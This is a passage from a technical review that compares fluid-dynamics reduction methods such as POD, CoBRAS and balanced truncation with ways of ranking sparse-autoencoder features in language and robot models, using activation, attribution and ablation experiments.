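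The second system was a network of 101 connected oscillators, a rough model of firing neurons, in which all units sometimes fire together. Each oscillator has two variables, x and y, and y is about ten times smaller, so POD gave y almost no weight. It also gave more weight to the oscillators that fire most often. The CoBRAS modes had a sharp cusp at oscillator 23. Ansmann and colleagues had found in 2013 that a network-wide event becomes much more likely once 23 oscillators are active. A classifier using the first two CoBRAS coefficients predicted 87% of events within the next 50 time units and correctly identified 96% of quiet states.

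For the third system, a model of rogue waves in the ocean, the researchers adapted CoBRAS to events that occur in one place. Six modes accounted for 99% of the CoBRAS singular value total, while a localized form of POD needed more than twice as many to reach 99% of its own total. These shares measure different things, so the prediction results are more informative. The classifier predicted 92.7% of the coming waves and correctly identified 97.7% of the quiet cases.

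POD is a weak baseline in these comparisons because it receives no information about which output matters. The results show that considering sensitivity as well as energy helps a great deal, but they don't establish that CoBRAS is the best way to use sensitivity. The control experiments are stronger evidence, because if pushing a few coordinates stops an event from forming, those coordinates causally influence the event rather than merely correlate with it.

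### What a sensitivity ranking costs

POD needs only recorded snapshots. Every method that weighs sensitivity also needs gradients, and one adjoint run takes about as much computation as a forward run of the same length. For the jet, Otto and colleagues made 120 adjoint runs, which together took about as much computation as 48 full simulations of a trajectory. At their figure of about three minutes per simulation on a laptop, that is roughly two and a half hours. The resulting 40-mode model simulated a trajectory in half a second.

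Often the greater obstacle is that many simulation programs, like experiments, have no adjoint. Zolman and colleagues wrote their simulators in a framework that computes gradients by backpropagation, which is also what makes gradient rankings of SAE features practical. For the Kolmogorov flow, they also trained a neural network on snapshots to predict the next state and took gradients through the network. The first two modes were nearly identical to those from the true simulator. This is encouraging, but a network can predict well and still have inaccurate gradients, and the researchers list better gradients among the open problems.

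A sensitivity ranking also requires choosing an output. In the channel, the energy-curve and resonance tests required different modes, and in the Kolmogorov flow the ranking is specific to energy dissipation. POD makes this choice implicitly by treating the present state as the output to reproduce.

CoBRAS reduces to POD when the output is the full state and the time horizon is zero, because then F(x) = x and W_g is the identity matrix. A short horizon gives a ranking close to POD's and may miss disturbances that take time to grow. In chaotic systems, gradients grow exponentially with time, so a few very large gradient samples can dominate W_g if the horizon is very long. Between these extremes, the exact horizon may matter little. In the three-variable system, accuracy was about the same for every horizon of four or more steps, and for the jet, longer horizons gave similar or slightly better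 models. Zolman and colleagues used horizons from 4 to 200 time units, depending on the system.

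## Ranking dictionary features by how strongly and how often they activate

The rankings of SAE features that require the least computation need only recorded data, as POD does. A researcher runs a language model over a body of text, passes the activation vectors through the encoder, and summarizes each feature's activation zⱼ in a single number, without computing gradients or choosing an output. Five such numbers are in common use.

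| Score | Definition | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | Average of zⱼ over all tokens | Finding features that are busy throughout a dataset |
| Maximum activation | Largest zⱼ in the dataset | Finding passages that show what a feature responds to |
| Firing frequency | Share of tokens with zⱼ > 0 | Discarding dead features and ones that fire almost everywhere |
| Contribution to explained variance | Rise in reconstruction error without the feature | Keeping what one needs to rebuild the activations |
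| Difference between prompt sets | Mean zⱼ on one set minus the mean on another | Finding candidates for a given behavior |

These scores can rank features differently even when the features have equal energy. In the earlier example of a frequent, weak feature and a rare, strong one, the frequent feature scores 100 times higher on firing frequency and 10 times higher on mean activation, but the rare feature scores 10 times higher on maximum activation.

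The last score in the table is the only one that refers to a behavior. To look for features involved in refusing requests, for example, one could compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) does something similar for text classifiers. Its tool takes the news articles that activate a feature and computes, say, the share that are about science but that the model labels as business. Sorting 6,144 features by this share puts those that most often accompany that mistake at the top. Five doctoral students who tried the tool generally found the rankings helpful. A high share is only a correlation, though, and it can arise by chance if a feature fires on very few articles, so users should also check the firing frequency, which the tool displays in the same table.

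### TopK as an energy ranking

A TopK SAE already ranks features by energy on each token, whatever score is used to rank them afterward. Feature j adds the vector zⱼdⱼ to the reconstruction, and its energy is the squared length of that vector, zⱼ²‖dⱼ‖². If every decoder direction has length one, the features with the k largest activations are also the k features with the most energy on that token.

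*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes unit-length decoder directions as standard practice. The training procedure for *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, restores the unit length after every batch. Otherwise the SAE could halve an activation and double the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction. In a dictionary without unit lengths, the scale of each feature's raw activations is arbitrary, so one should multiply each activation by the length of its direction before ranking.

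If the active directions were orthogonal as well, keeping the k largest would be provably the best choice, because the squared error would be the sum of the squared activations that one dropped. To that extent TopK and POD share a theorem. The difference is that POD sorts its modes once, by average energy, while TopK sorts the features again on every token. The counterpart of a POD eigenvalue is the average over the dataset,

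Eⱼ = mean(zⱼ²) · ‖dⱼ‖²,

and this is what "the energy of a feature" means below.

### Why the energies do not add up

The squared length of an SAE's reconstruction (leaving out the constant b_pre) is

‖Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² = Σⱼ zⱼ²‖dⱼ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩.

The first sum averages to the total of the energies, and the second contains the overlaps. In POD, the second sum vanishes. The modes are orthogonal, and their coefficients are uncorrelated with mean zero; either property alone would make the sum average to zero. An SAE has neither property. Its decoder directions overlap, and because activations are never negative, the average of zᵢzⱼ is positive for any two features that ever fire together.

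Suppose two unit-length directions have a cosine of −0.9, and both features have an activation of 1. Each feature has energy 1, but the total energy, measured as the squared length of their sum, is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Removing one feature raises the total from 0.2 to 1, whereas removing a POD mode can only lower it.

The same pair shows why "contribution to explained variance" needs a careful definition. Suppose the two features reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the error starts at zero.

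| Change | Squared error afterward |
|---|---|
| Remove the first feature, leave the second at 1 | 1 |
| Remove the first, then refit the second (to 0.1) | 0.19 |
| Remove both | 0.2 |

The first row equals the feature's energy, Eⱼ. In general, removing feature j raises the mean squared error by Eⱼ + 2 · mean(zⱼ⟨e, dⱼ⟩), where e = x − x̂ is the error before the removal. The second term is zero when e is zero or orthogonal to dⱼ. Energy is therefore a good measure of how much the error rises when one feature is deleted and all the others stay fixed, but a poor guide to the effect of deleting a group, or to how much information would be lost if the remaining features could adjust.

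Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, give a bound on the discrepancy. Let ε be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary of h unit-length directions. If the reconstruction is exact, then

(1 − ε(h − 1)) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖x‖² ≤ (1 + ε(h − 1)) ‖z‖².

With thousands of features, ε(h − 1) is usually too large for the bound to be useful. But inactive features add nothing to the sums, so we can replace h with k, the number of active features. For k = 2 and ε = 0.9, the lower limit is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which the example reaches exactly. With 32 active features, the lower limit is above zero only if ε is below about 0.03.

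Real dictionaries are far from that. Lee and colleagues compare the overlap between feature directions with √(20 ln h / d), a loose upper limit on the overlap that a dictionary of h features needs in d dimensions. The limit is about 0.5 for a dictionary 16 times as large as GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, and they report that trained decoders often exceed it. They also note that an SAE can reconstruct a vector perfectly while its activations are too large overall, which happens when directions partly cancel. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that individual energies mean much.

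Cancellation between features can make an energy ranking put them in the wrong order. If we add to the example a third feature at right angles to the other two, with activation 0.9, the full vector has squared length 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. An energy ranking puts the third feature last, yet keeping it alone leaves a squared error of only 0.2. Keeping the top two leaves 0.81, and keeping only the top one leaves 1.81, more than the 1.01 left by keeping nothing.

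Training discourages such arrangements only at the value of k in use. When Gao and colleagues allowed more active features at test time than in training, the reconstruction improved slightly at first and then became substantially worse, whereas adding a POD mode never makes a reconstruction worse. They fixed the problem by also training on the error with 4k active features, which made the reconstruction slightly less accurate at k itself. An SAE can therefore learn a well-behaved order, which POD has by construction.

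TopK also limits what any later ranking can find. If a feature has a weak activation but a strong effect on the output, TopK may set it to zero before a researcher has the chance to test it. Ilak and Rowley warned against the same sequence in flows. (Gradient SAEs, a variant that also uses gradients to choose the active features, are one response.)

### A causal test in robot policies

The obvious way to check an activation ranking is to delete its top features and measure the effect. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* with two neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Success at a task, such as putting a bowl on a plate, can be measured without interpreting the features.

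They compared four rankings:

- **Task-mean** orders features by average activation over the whole task.
- **Window-mean** orders them by average activation in the 11 time steps around key moments of the arm's motion.
- **Event-aligned** uses the same windows but subtracts the average within each window, then scores how well the remainder matches a spike, a step up or a step down. A feature that is constantly active scores zero.
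- **Random** draws from the features that fire at least once and that the other three did not select.

The key moments come from the path of the robot's hand alone, so they don't depend on the SAE. The researchers took the top five features from each ranking for the OpenVLA policy and the top three for the π0.5 policy. They set one feature at a time to zero in simulation and averaged the results. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, with ranges over four layers for the two parts of π0.5.

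| Ranking | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5, vision-language part | π0.5, action part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-aligned | −19.2 | −0.7 to −2.7 | −81.2 to −96.4 |
| Window-mean | −4.2 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Task-mean | −4.5 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −96.2 to −96.4 |
| Random | +0.7 | −0.3 to −1.0 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

OpenVLA succeeded in 68.0% of trials without any edit, and π0.5 in about 96% to 97%.

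In OpenVLA, the two activation rankings, task-mean and window-mean, did better than chance, but the event-aligned ranking found features with more than four times the effect. It did better because it looked for changes in activation instead of large activations. Looking near the key moments did not help by itself, since window-mean did no better than task-mean. Those two rankings shared 95% of their top features, and each shared only 5% with the event-aligned ranking.

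The results for π0.5 support that conclusion less. In the action part, ranking by activation worked at least as well as ranking by events. Nearly every selected feature brought the policy close to total failure, so the test could separate the selected features from random ones but couldn't order them. In the vision-language part, no single feature had much effect under any ranking.

Edit size is also a confound. Zeroing a strongly active feature moves the hidden state further than zeroing a weak one, so activation rankings may favor features that produce large edits over those with important directions. The event-aligned score has the same problem because it removes a feature's average level but still rewards large swings. To control for edit size, Jin and colleagues reduced the selected feature to 60% of its activation and compared this with moving the hidden state equally far in other directions.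 In the last layer of π0.5's action part, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% for the SAE feature, 79.5% for a principal component chosen by the same kind of event score, and 89.0% for a direction from a random orthogonal set. So a good part of the damage came from the size of the edit, and the SAE feature had little advantage over the principal component. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a clear effect.

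The event-aligned features were not specific to their events either. In OpenVLA, suppressing a feature lowered performance by 17.8 points on the task used to select it and by 17.3 points on a different task. The researchers suggest that many of these features are involved in movements the tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

The best features to delete can also differ from the best features to amplify. On each of two bowl-moving tasks, the researchers screened three ranked and three random features from π0.5. On one task, raising a ranked feature to 1.5 times its activation made the robot lift the bowl 7.2 cm higher. On the other, only a random feature worked, adding 6.1 cm. The robot still completed the task in every trial. The rankings therefore left out at least one feature that would have been useful for control.

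The same experiments closely parallel the cylinder wake, where eight POD modes captured almost all the energy but simulated the flow poorly. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the hidden states, but when the researchers replaced the hidden states with its reconstructions, the robot never succeeded. At the last layer, the SAE explained 99.5% and the robot succeeded 34.8% of the time, about half the normal rate. Yet an SAE in π0.5 that explained only 96.3% left the success rate intact. Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failures to the way it chooses each movement from a set of discrete values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the mistakes accumulate as the robot moves. The mechanism differs from that in the wake, but in both cases a tiny share of the variance can strongly affect what happens next.

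### Firing frequency and estimated influence

Firing frequency is a weaker sign of a feature's influence than mean activation. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) studied 20 SAEs of four architectures. For each feature, they recorded the share of tokens on which it fires and whether it belongs to a "causal" set of features with high estimated influence on the output. The overall rank correlation between the two was 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1, below the 0.70 they had set as the threshold for success before running the study.

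The sign of the correlation depended on the architecture. In three of the architectures it was negative, between −0.70 and −0.10, so features that fired rarely were more likely to be in the causal set. In TopK SAEs it was +0.74. Sarkar and Deka attribute the positive correlation to the TopK rule, which links how often a feature fires to how strongly it activates. Their influence score is sensitive to activation strength, so this link raises the correlation.

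That score is an attribution, meaning the activation multiplied by the gradient of a measure of change in the output, averaged in absolute value over inputs. A feature adds nothing to its own score on inputs where it is inactive, so the score should favor frequent features. This makes the negative correlations more surprising than the positive one. But attribution only estimates the effect of changing a feature's activation. In a check on Google's Gemma 2 2B, Sarkar and Deka found that the estimates agreed well with the effects of swapping in activations from other inputs (a rank correlation of 0.838) and much less well with the effects of setting activations to zero (0.36). The study therefore shows that frequent features need not have high attribution, but it doesn't establish whether they matter less under ablation.

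Sarkar and Deka also compared SAEs with between 16,384 and 1,048,576 features on one layer of the same model. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of features that fired on more than one token in 10,000 grew by a factor of 15.6, from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number above a fixed attribution threshold grew by a factor of only 4.35, from 328 to 1,427. This suggests that a researcher who keeps every feature that fires regularly will mostly add features with little influence as dictionaries grow, but the result depends on the threshold. When they lowered the threshold tenfold, the number of features above it grew by a factor of 21.4, faster than the number of firing features, and the result failed the robustness check they had specified in advance. The safer reading is that the number of highly influential features grows slowly, while the number with some small influence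 may not.

### Autoencoders applied to flows

Researchers can rank features learned from fluid data by a physical quantity and can compare them with decompositions that fluid dynamicists already understand. Three studies have done one or the other.

Mo, Traverso and Magri (2024), in *Decoder decomposition for the analysis of the latent space of nonlinear autoencoders*, worked with ordinary autoencoders, which compress a flow into a few latent variables instead of a large sparse dictionary. Latent variables have no built-in order, and a nonlinear decoder mixes their effects. The researchers used POD modes as a reference. They changed one latent variable Zᵢ slightly, decoded the result, and measured how much the coefficient Bⱼ of POD mode j changed in the output. The score is the average size of that response,

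εᵢⱼ = mean |∂Bⱼ/∂Zᵢ|,

after normalizing for the latent variable's standard deviation. This is a sensitivity ranking, but of the decoder's output at the same instant, so it has no bearing on which variables govern the flow's future. There is one ranking for each POD mode, which lets the user ask for a particular structure.

The method was tested on wind-tunnel measurements from 64 pressure sensors on the base of a blunt-ended body. Earlier work had identified the first two POD modes with vortex shedding and the third with a slower pulsation. Of the autoencoder's 28 latent variables, the same two ranked highest for each of the first two modes. When the other 26 were set to zero, over 99% of the output's energy lay in two patterns that resembled vortex shedding, and the pulsation disappeared. The patterns were slightly distorted because the other variables had carried some of the information.

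The method separated structures less well in the simpler wake of a cylinder. An autoencoder with two latent variables reproduced that wake accurately, but each of the first six POD modes depended on both variables, so neither could be dropped. A ranking can show that two components are entangled, but it may not show how to separate them.

Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an SAE to a surrogate, a neural network that imitates a fluid simulation with much less computation. The surrogate predicts the flow past a cylinder on a mesh and represents each mesh point by 128 numbers, which the SAE expands into 1,024 features. They ranked the features by variance, by mean absolute activation and by entropy, which is high when a feature's activations spread over many different values. For each measure, they compared the top 50 features over the whole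 simulation with the top 50 at each time step. The overlap rose and fell in step with the vortex shedding and was lowest for entropy. A single ranking over all the data can therefore miss features that matter only during part of a cycle, just as POD can miss brief events.

Hu and Liu then used vorticity, the local rate of rotation, to check the selections. They added up the selected features' activations at each mesh point and counted how many of the most active points were among the 10% with the highest vorticity.

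| Method | Share of selected points with high vorticity | Share of high-vorticity points found |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features by variance | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| SAE features by mean absolute activation | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| SAE features by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Length of the surrogate's own vector | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Random points | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The rankings gain little over the simplest baseline, which uses no SAE and only looks at where the surrogate's vectors are longest. That baseline works as well as the entropy ranking and nearly as well as the other two. The principal-component baseline was at a disadvantage because it used one component for every eight selected features. The test shows only that the active features are in the right place, not that the surrogate uses them to predict the flow.

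The hardest case is Walrus, a larger and more general model from the Polymathic project that predicts many kinds of fluids and other continuous materials. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained an SAE on one layer of Walrus. The dictionary had more than 20,000 features, so they used enstrophy to decide which ones to examine. Enstrophy is the squared vorticity added up over the flow, and it gives small, fast-rotating structures more weight than kinetic energy does. They chose a simple test, shear flow, and compared which features the model used as they varied the parameters of the simulation.

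Some groups of features played similar roles across setups, but only intermittently, and they did not match the standard physical decompositions cleanly. Walrus also made systematic errors, spreading energy too widely at times and concentrating it too much at others, and the researchers linked part of these errors to changes in which features were active. Enstrophy thus gave them a physically motivated place to start, and the features had some diagnostic value even without a familiar physical meaning. The mismatch with standard decompositions may arise because Walrus represents shear flow in an unusual but effective way, or it may come from the SAE or from examining a single layer. A ranking by enstrophy can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures how features relate to the flow, not how the model uses them.

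## Ranking dictionary features by their effect on the model's output

An activation score describes what the model's state contains. To learn what a feature does, a researcher has to change it and measure the response. The most direct way is ablation, which takes three steps for each feature and prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt, encode the activation vector x at the chosen layer, and record an output F. This is usually a single number, such as the log-probability of the correct answer or the prediction loss.
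2. Replace x with x − zⱼdⱼ at every token where feature j is active. This removes the feature's own contribution and keeps the other features and the SAE's reconstruction error.
3. Run the remaining layers again and record the change in F.

The feature's score is the average change over a set of prompts. If the average uses signed changes, a feature that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half scores zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation. The edit can also vary. Mean ablation sets the activation to a typical value instead of zero, patching copies it from another prompt, and steering adds a fixed multiple of dⱼ.

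Ablation needs a separate forward pass for every active feature on every prompt. With 32 active features per token, a 20-token prompt can have up to 640 of them. Attribution avoids this cost with a first-order estimate. If g is the gradient of F with respect to x, then

F(x − zⱼdⱼ) − F(x) ≈ −zⱼ⟨dⱼ, g⟩.

One backward pass gives g at every token, and multiplying by the decoder matrix then gives the estimates for all features at once.

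That backward pass is an adjoint simulation. Let each layer compute x_{ℓ+1} = f_ℓ(x_ℓ), with Jacobian J_ℓ (the matrix of its partial derivatives). A small disturbance travels forward as δx_{ℓ+1} = J_ℓ δx_ℓ, and backpropagation computes

g_ℓ = J_ℓᵀ g_{ℓ+1},

starting from the gradient at the last layer. A linearized flow simulation also multiplies the disturbance by a matrix at each time step, and its adjoint multiplies by the transposes in reverse order. In both cases ⟨g_ℓ, δx_ℓ⟩ is the same at every step and equals the first-order change in the output. The two fields therefore share the mathematics here exactly. The only difference is that the matrix changes from layer to layer in a network, as it does from step to step in a nonlinear flow.

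### What activation scores leave undetermined

Researchers often choose features by how their activations vary with a behavior, then steer with or ablate those features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that scores based on this variation do not, in general, determine the effect of steering or ablation.

The proof needs only a little linear algebra. Let x₁, …, x_s be the activations observed on s prompts, and let V be the space spanned by their differences. Choose a vector ζ perpendicular to V and define an alternative response

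G(x) = F(x) + ⟨ζ, x − x₁⟩.

G equals F on every observed prompt, so any score computed from the activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference between class averages or the slope of a fitted line, is the same for both. But G adds ⟨ζ, ū⟩ to the first-order effect of an edit with average ū. If ū has any component outside V, we can choose ζ to give the effect under G any size and either sign.

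The theorem assumes that G is a possible response, which is reasonable if only the recorded data are available. Someone with the model's weights can resolve the ambiguity by computing the gradient of the true F. The condition on ū is also easy to meet in practice. In the evaluation by Guo and colleagues, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so V had at most ten dimensions out of thousands, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside it. With enough varied prompts, V could fill the whole space, and this proof would no longer apply.

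The same idea underlies the earlier fluid argument that a small number of state-output pairs cannot reveal a flow's sensitive directions. Output values at a few points do not constrain the slope in directions that those points do not span. Otto and colleagues consider a linear output with only a few sensitive directions, while Guo and colleagues allow nonlinear responses and ask about the effect of one specified edit. The remedy in both cases is to compute gradients.

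### Three sources of error

Plenty of data would not by itself make an activation score a good guide to interventions. To see why, Guo and colleagues turn the score into a prediction. They fit a straight line, called a probe, that relates the output to ⟨dⱼ, x⟩ at the last token. Multiplying the line's slope β by the distance that an edit moves this quantity on average gives the probe-implied change ρ. Let α be the attribution, now averaged over prompts. Their theorem splits the gap exactly:

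ρ − α = (Stein residual) + (omitted-variable term) − (edit-gradient covariance).

| Term | Source of the error | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The response is curved, so the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt | F = tanh(x), with prompts at x = −3 and x = 3. The line between them has slope 0.33, but the slope at either point is 0.01 |
| Omitted-variable term | Quantities vary together in the data, but the edit moves only one of them | x₁ and x₂ are always equal and F = x₂. A probe on x₁ has slope 1, but editing x₁ alone does nothing |
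| Edit-gradient covariance | The edit is largest on the prompts where the model is most sensitive | A feature fires on 1 prompt in 100 with activation 10, and F has slope 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Ablation changes F by −0.1 on average, but the average edit times the average slope is −0.001 |

The covariance is zero for steering, which applies the same edit to every prompt. It matters for ablation because SAE features fire rarely. On GPT-2, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for 52% of the feature-task pairs and reversed the sign of the estimate for 26%. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 17% and 4%. Researchers should therefore multiply activation by gradient on each prompt before averaging.

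### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested these results on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for each task. They chose features on one set of 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755.

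In the central experiment, they zeroed single features and compared the actual change on each prompt with the two predictions.

| Model | Prompt-feature pairs | Mean error, gradient | Mean error, probe | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 0.026 | 0.329 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10,727 | 0.097 | 0.216 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29,180 | 0.082 | 0.196 | 93% | 17% |
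| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,782 | 0.009 | 0.308 | 97% | 35% |

The probe's sign scores are worse than chance, in large part because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last token's activations, so it predicts no change for a feature that is inactive there. In a later check, the researchers gave it activations averaged over all tokens. It then rarely predicted zero, but its sign still disagreed with the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. The probe is therefore a poor guide even when it rarely predicts zero, though the scores in the table make it look worse than it is.

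The probe also overestimated the size of effects. When the researchers steered by a quarter of a standard deviation, the attribution matched the response almost perfectly, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. Some overestimate was likely because they had chosen these features for their large slopes, but the attribution was still only about 3% to 5% of the slope for features chosen in another way.

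In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features with FDFI, an importance score that allows for features varying together. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353, while removing the feature ranked 23rd out of 39 raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter of the size. Attribution, which uses a single backward pass, had predicted both changes closely. The example shows that edit size, a confound in the robot experiments, doesn't always decide the outcome. It is only an illustration, because the researchers picked it after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have done better on the task.

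A test on held-out prompts gives better evidence that attribution improves the choice of features. For each task, the researchers used each ranking to choose up to ten features, then ablated each set on prompts not used for the attribution ranking. The sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe's slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects in 24 of the 28 than sets chosen by the difference between class averages, the score that most resembles comparing two prompt sets. They also had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23, but smaller effects on average on Gemma 2 2B, and the overall advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. The test also favors attribution, because attribution estimates the quantity that the test measures. Even so, the usual activation scores missed much of the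 influence on the output. Ablating the sets chosen by the probe's slope moved the output by 0.03 standard deviations or less on every model, compared with 0.31 to 2.17 for the attribution sets.

### Dictionaries trained for downstream effect

A ranking can only order the features that a dictionary contains. Two methods from 2024 account for effects on the model's output during training, so that the dictionary is more likely to contain features for influential directions.

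Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, began by adding random disturbances to the outputs of GPT-2's layers. The length of a disturbance was only weakly correlated with the resulting change in loss, and the effect varied by as much as a factor of 1,000 with direction. The first-order estimate from the gradient was a much better predictor, especially for small disturbances and later layers. They therefore changed the rule by which a TopK SAE picks its active features. Their gradient SAE keeps the k features with the largest values of

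zⱼ + β zⱼ |⟨dⱼ, ∇L⟩|,

where L is the language model's prediction loss and β is a weight (unrelated to the probe's slope). The training loss is still the reconstruction error.

The gradient SAE scores a feature by its activation plus β times the size of its attribution. When β is large, this score is close to a product of activation and sensitivity. Balanced truncation scores a direction the same way in the simplest case, where the variables are uncorrelated and each affects a separate output. The resemblance is limited because the gradient SAE scores features one at a time on each token and ignores the overlaps between them.

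On one layer of GPT-2 small, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary TopK SAEs and preserved the model's predictions slightly better. With 32 active features, 34% of the gradient SAEs' features were dead, versus 43% for TopK. The clearest gain was in steering, where adding a gradient SAE feature's direction raised the probability of its associated tokens, on average, more than five times as much as adding a TopK feature's direction did, with less effect on other tokens. Olmo and colleagues found that the strongest features in the two kinds of dictionary were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE had fewer features that did nothing.

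Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the objective itself. They inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to minimize

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁.

Here y and ŷ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with the SAE, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and φ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This loss has no term for reconstructing x, so the SAE could produce the right output through computations that the original model does not use. To discourage this, a second version of the loss adds the squared error in the activations of all later layers.

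| SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | about 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | about 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | about 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE needed roughly twice as many active features to reach a similar loss, so many of its features must describe variation that hardly affects the output. The worry about routes was also justified, because the purely end-to-end SAE had much larger errors than the ordinary one at every later layer. The version with the extra term had nearly the same errors as the ordinary SAE in the last layers. Its features were at least as interpretable as the ordinary SAE's, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

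In fluid dynamics, the closest counterpart is TrOOP, which also optimizes the prediction directly, without an intermediate measure of importance.

Olmo and colleagues later cited evidence that end-to-end features have less influence than ordinary ones when researchers intervene on them. One proposed explanation is that the SAE meets its objective by using parts of the activation space that the model's activations rarely occupy. Other later work uses gradients to rank features without retraining the dictionary. Guo and colleagues trace their selection rule to a gradient-based method that Dong Shu and colleagues published in 2025. Ranking the features of an existing dictionary takes much less computation than retraining it, but can't recover an influential direction that is missing from the dictionary.

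### The Local Interaction Basis

An SAE dictionary has many overlapping directions. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) instead tried to find a better set of at most n directions by rotating and rescaling the activations. Their method, LIB, amounts to balanced truncation for one layer of a network.

LIB first whitens the activations by subtracting the mean μ and rescaling the principal components to unit variance. It then computes the Jacobian of the next layer with respect to the whitened activations at every data point, stacks these matrices and takes a singular value decomposition. The right singular vectors are the new directions, and each coordinate is scaled by its singular value.

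To compare this with the covariance balancing of CoBRAS, write the covariance of the centered activations as W_x = SSᵀ, and let x − μ = Sx̃, so that x̃ is the whitened activation. If J is the Jacobian with respect to x, the chain rule makes JS the Jacobian with respect to x̃. The singular vectors that LIB uses are therefore the eigenvectors of

E[(JS)ᵀ(JS)] = Sᵀ E[JᵀJ] S = Sᵀ W_g S,

because E[JᵀJ] is the gradient covariance W_g. Writing W_g = YYᵀ turns the right-hand side into (YᵀS)ᵀ(YᵀS). Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors V of YᵀS, and its eigenvalues are σ₁², σ₂², and so on. YᵀS is the very matrix that CoBRAS decomposes. The two methods give the same ranking, and their coordinates differ only in scale: σⱼ(Vᵀx̃)ⱼ for LIB and √σⱼ(Vᵀx̃)ⱼ for CoBRAS.

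CoBRAS and LIB still differ in two ways. CoBRAS usually measures the state from a steady flow, while LIB measures it from the average activation. CoBRAS also uses a list of future measurements as the output, while LIB uses the next layer, already expressed in its own LIB coordinates. Because LIB starts at the last layer and works backward, those coordinates reflect what matters in later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a global version that takes the Jacobian of the final layer directly, and found similar results. They used the same shortcut as Otto and colleagues, taking gradients of randomly weighted sums, in this case over token positions.

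LIB worked on two small problems. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add two numbers modulo 113. Between the attention and feed-forward sublayers, they counted 14 principal components and three LIB directions that had no apparent effect on later layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they deleted as many connections between directions in adjacent layers as they could without losing accuracy. LIB always needed fewer connections than principal components. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while the principal components spread this distinction over several directions. The network was using that single direction, because moving its value to the average for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

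LIB improved only slightly on principal components in language models. In GPT-2 small, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the connections with either method's directions before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB was only slightly ahead in some layers. The first four LIB directions tracked the token's position in the text, and most of the others had no clear meaning. LIB did consistently better than principal components on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model for which the researchers could use more data. They judged that even an improvement as large as the one on TinyStories-1M would not make GPT-2 much easier to understand.

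Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the assumption of at most n directions was wrong. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each concept its own axis. Both covariance matrices also average over tokens, so a direction that strongly affects the output on one token in 10,000 contributes little to either and ranks low, although an SAE might give it a feature.

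The error bound for covariance balancing guarantees only that the first r directions together preserve as much information about the output as possible. LIB also needed each direction to have a meaning and to interact with only a few others. Token position influences much of what attention does, so LIB may have ranked GPT-2's directions correctly without making them interpretable.

### Other Gramian analyses of networks

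Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, used nearly the same calculation for compression. For each layer they computed the activation covariance G_c, the matrix G_o = E[JᵀJ] for the network's final outputs, and the combination

B = G_c^{1/2} G_o G_c^{1/2}.

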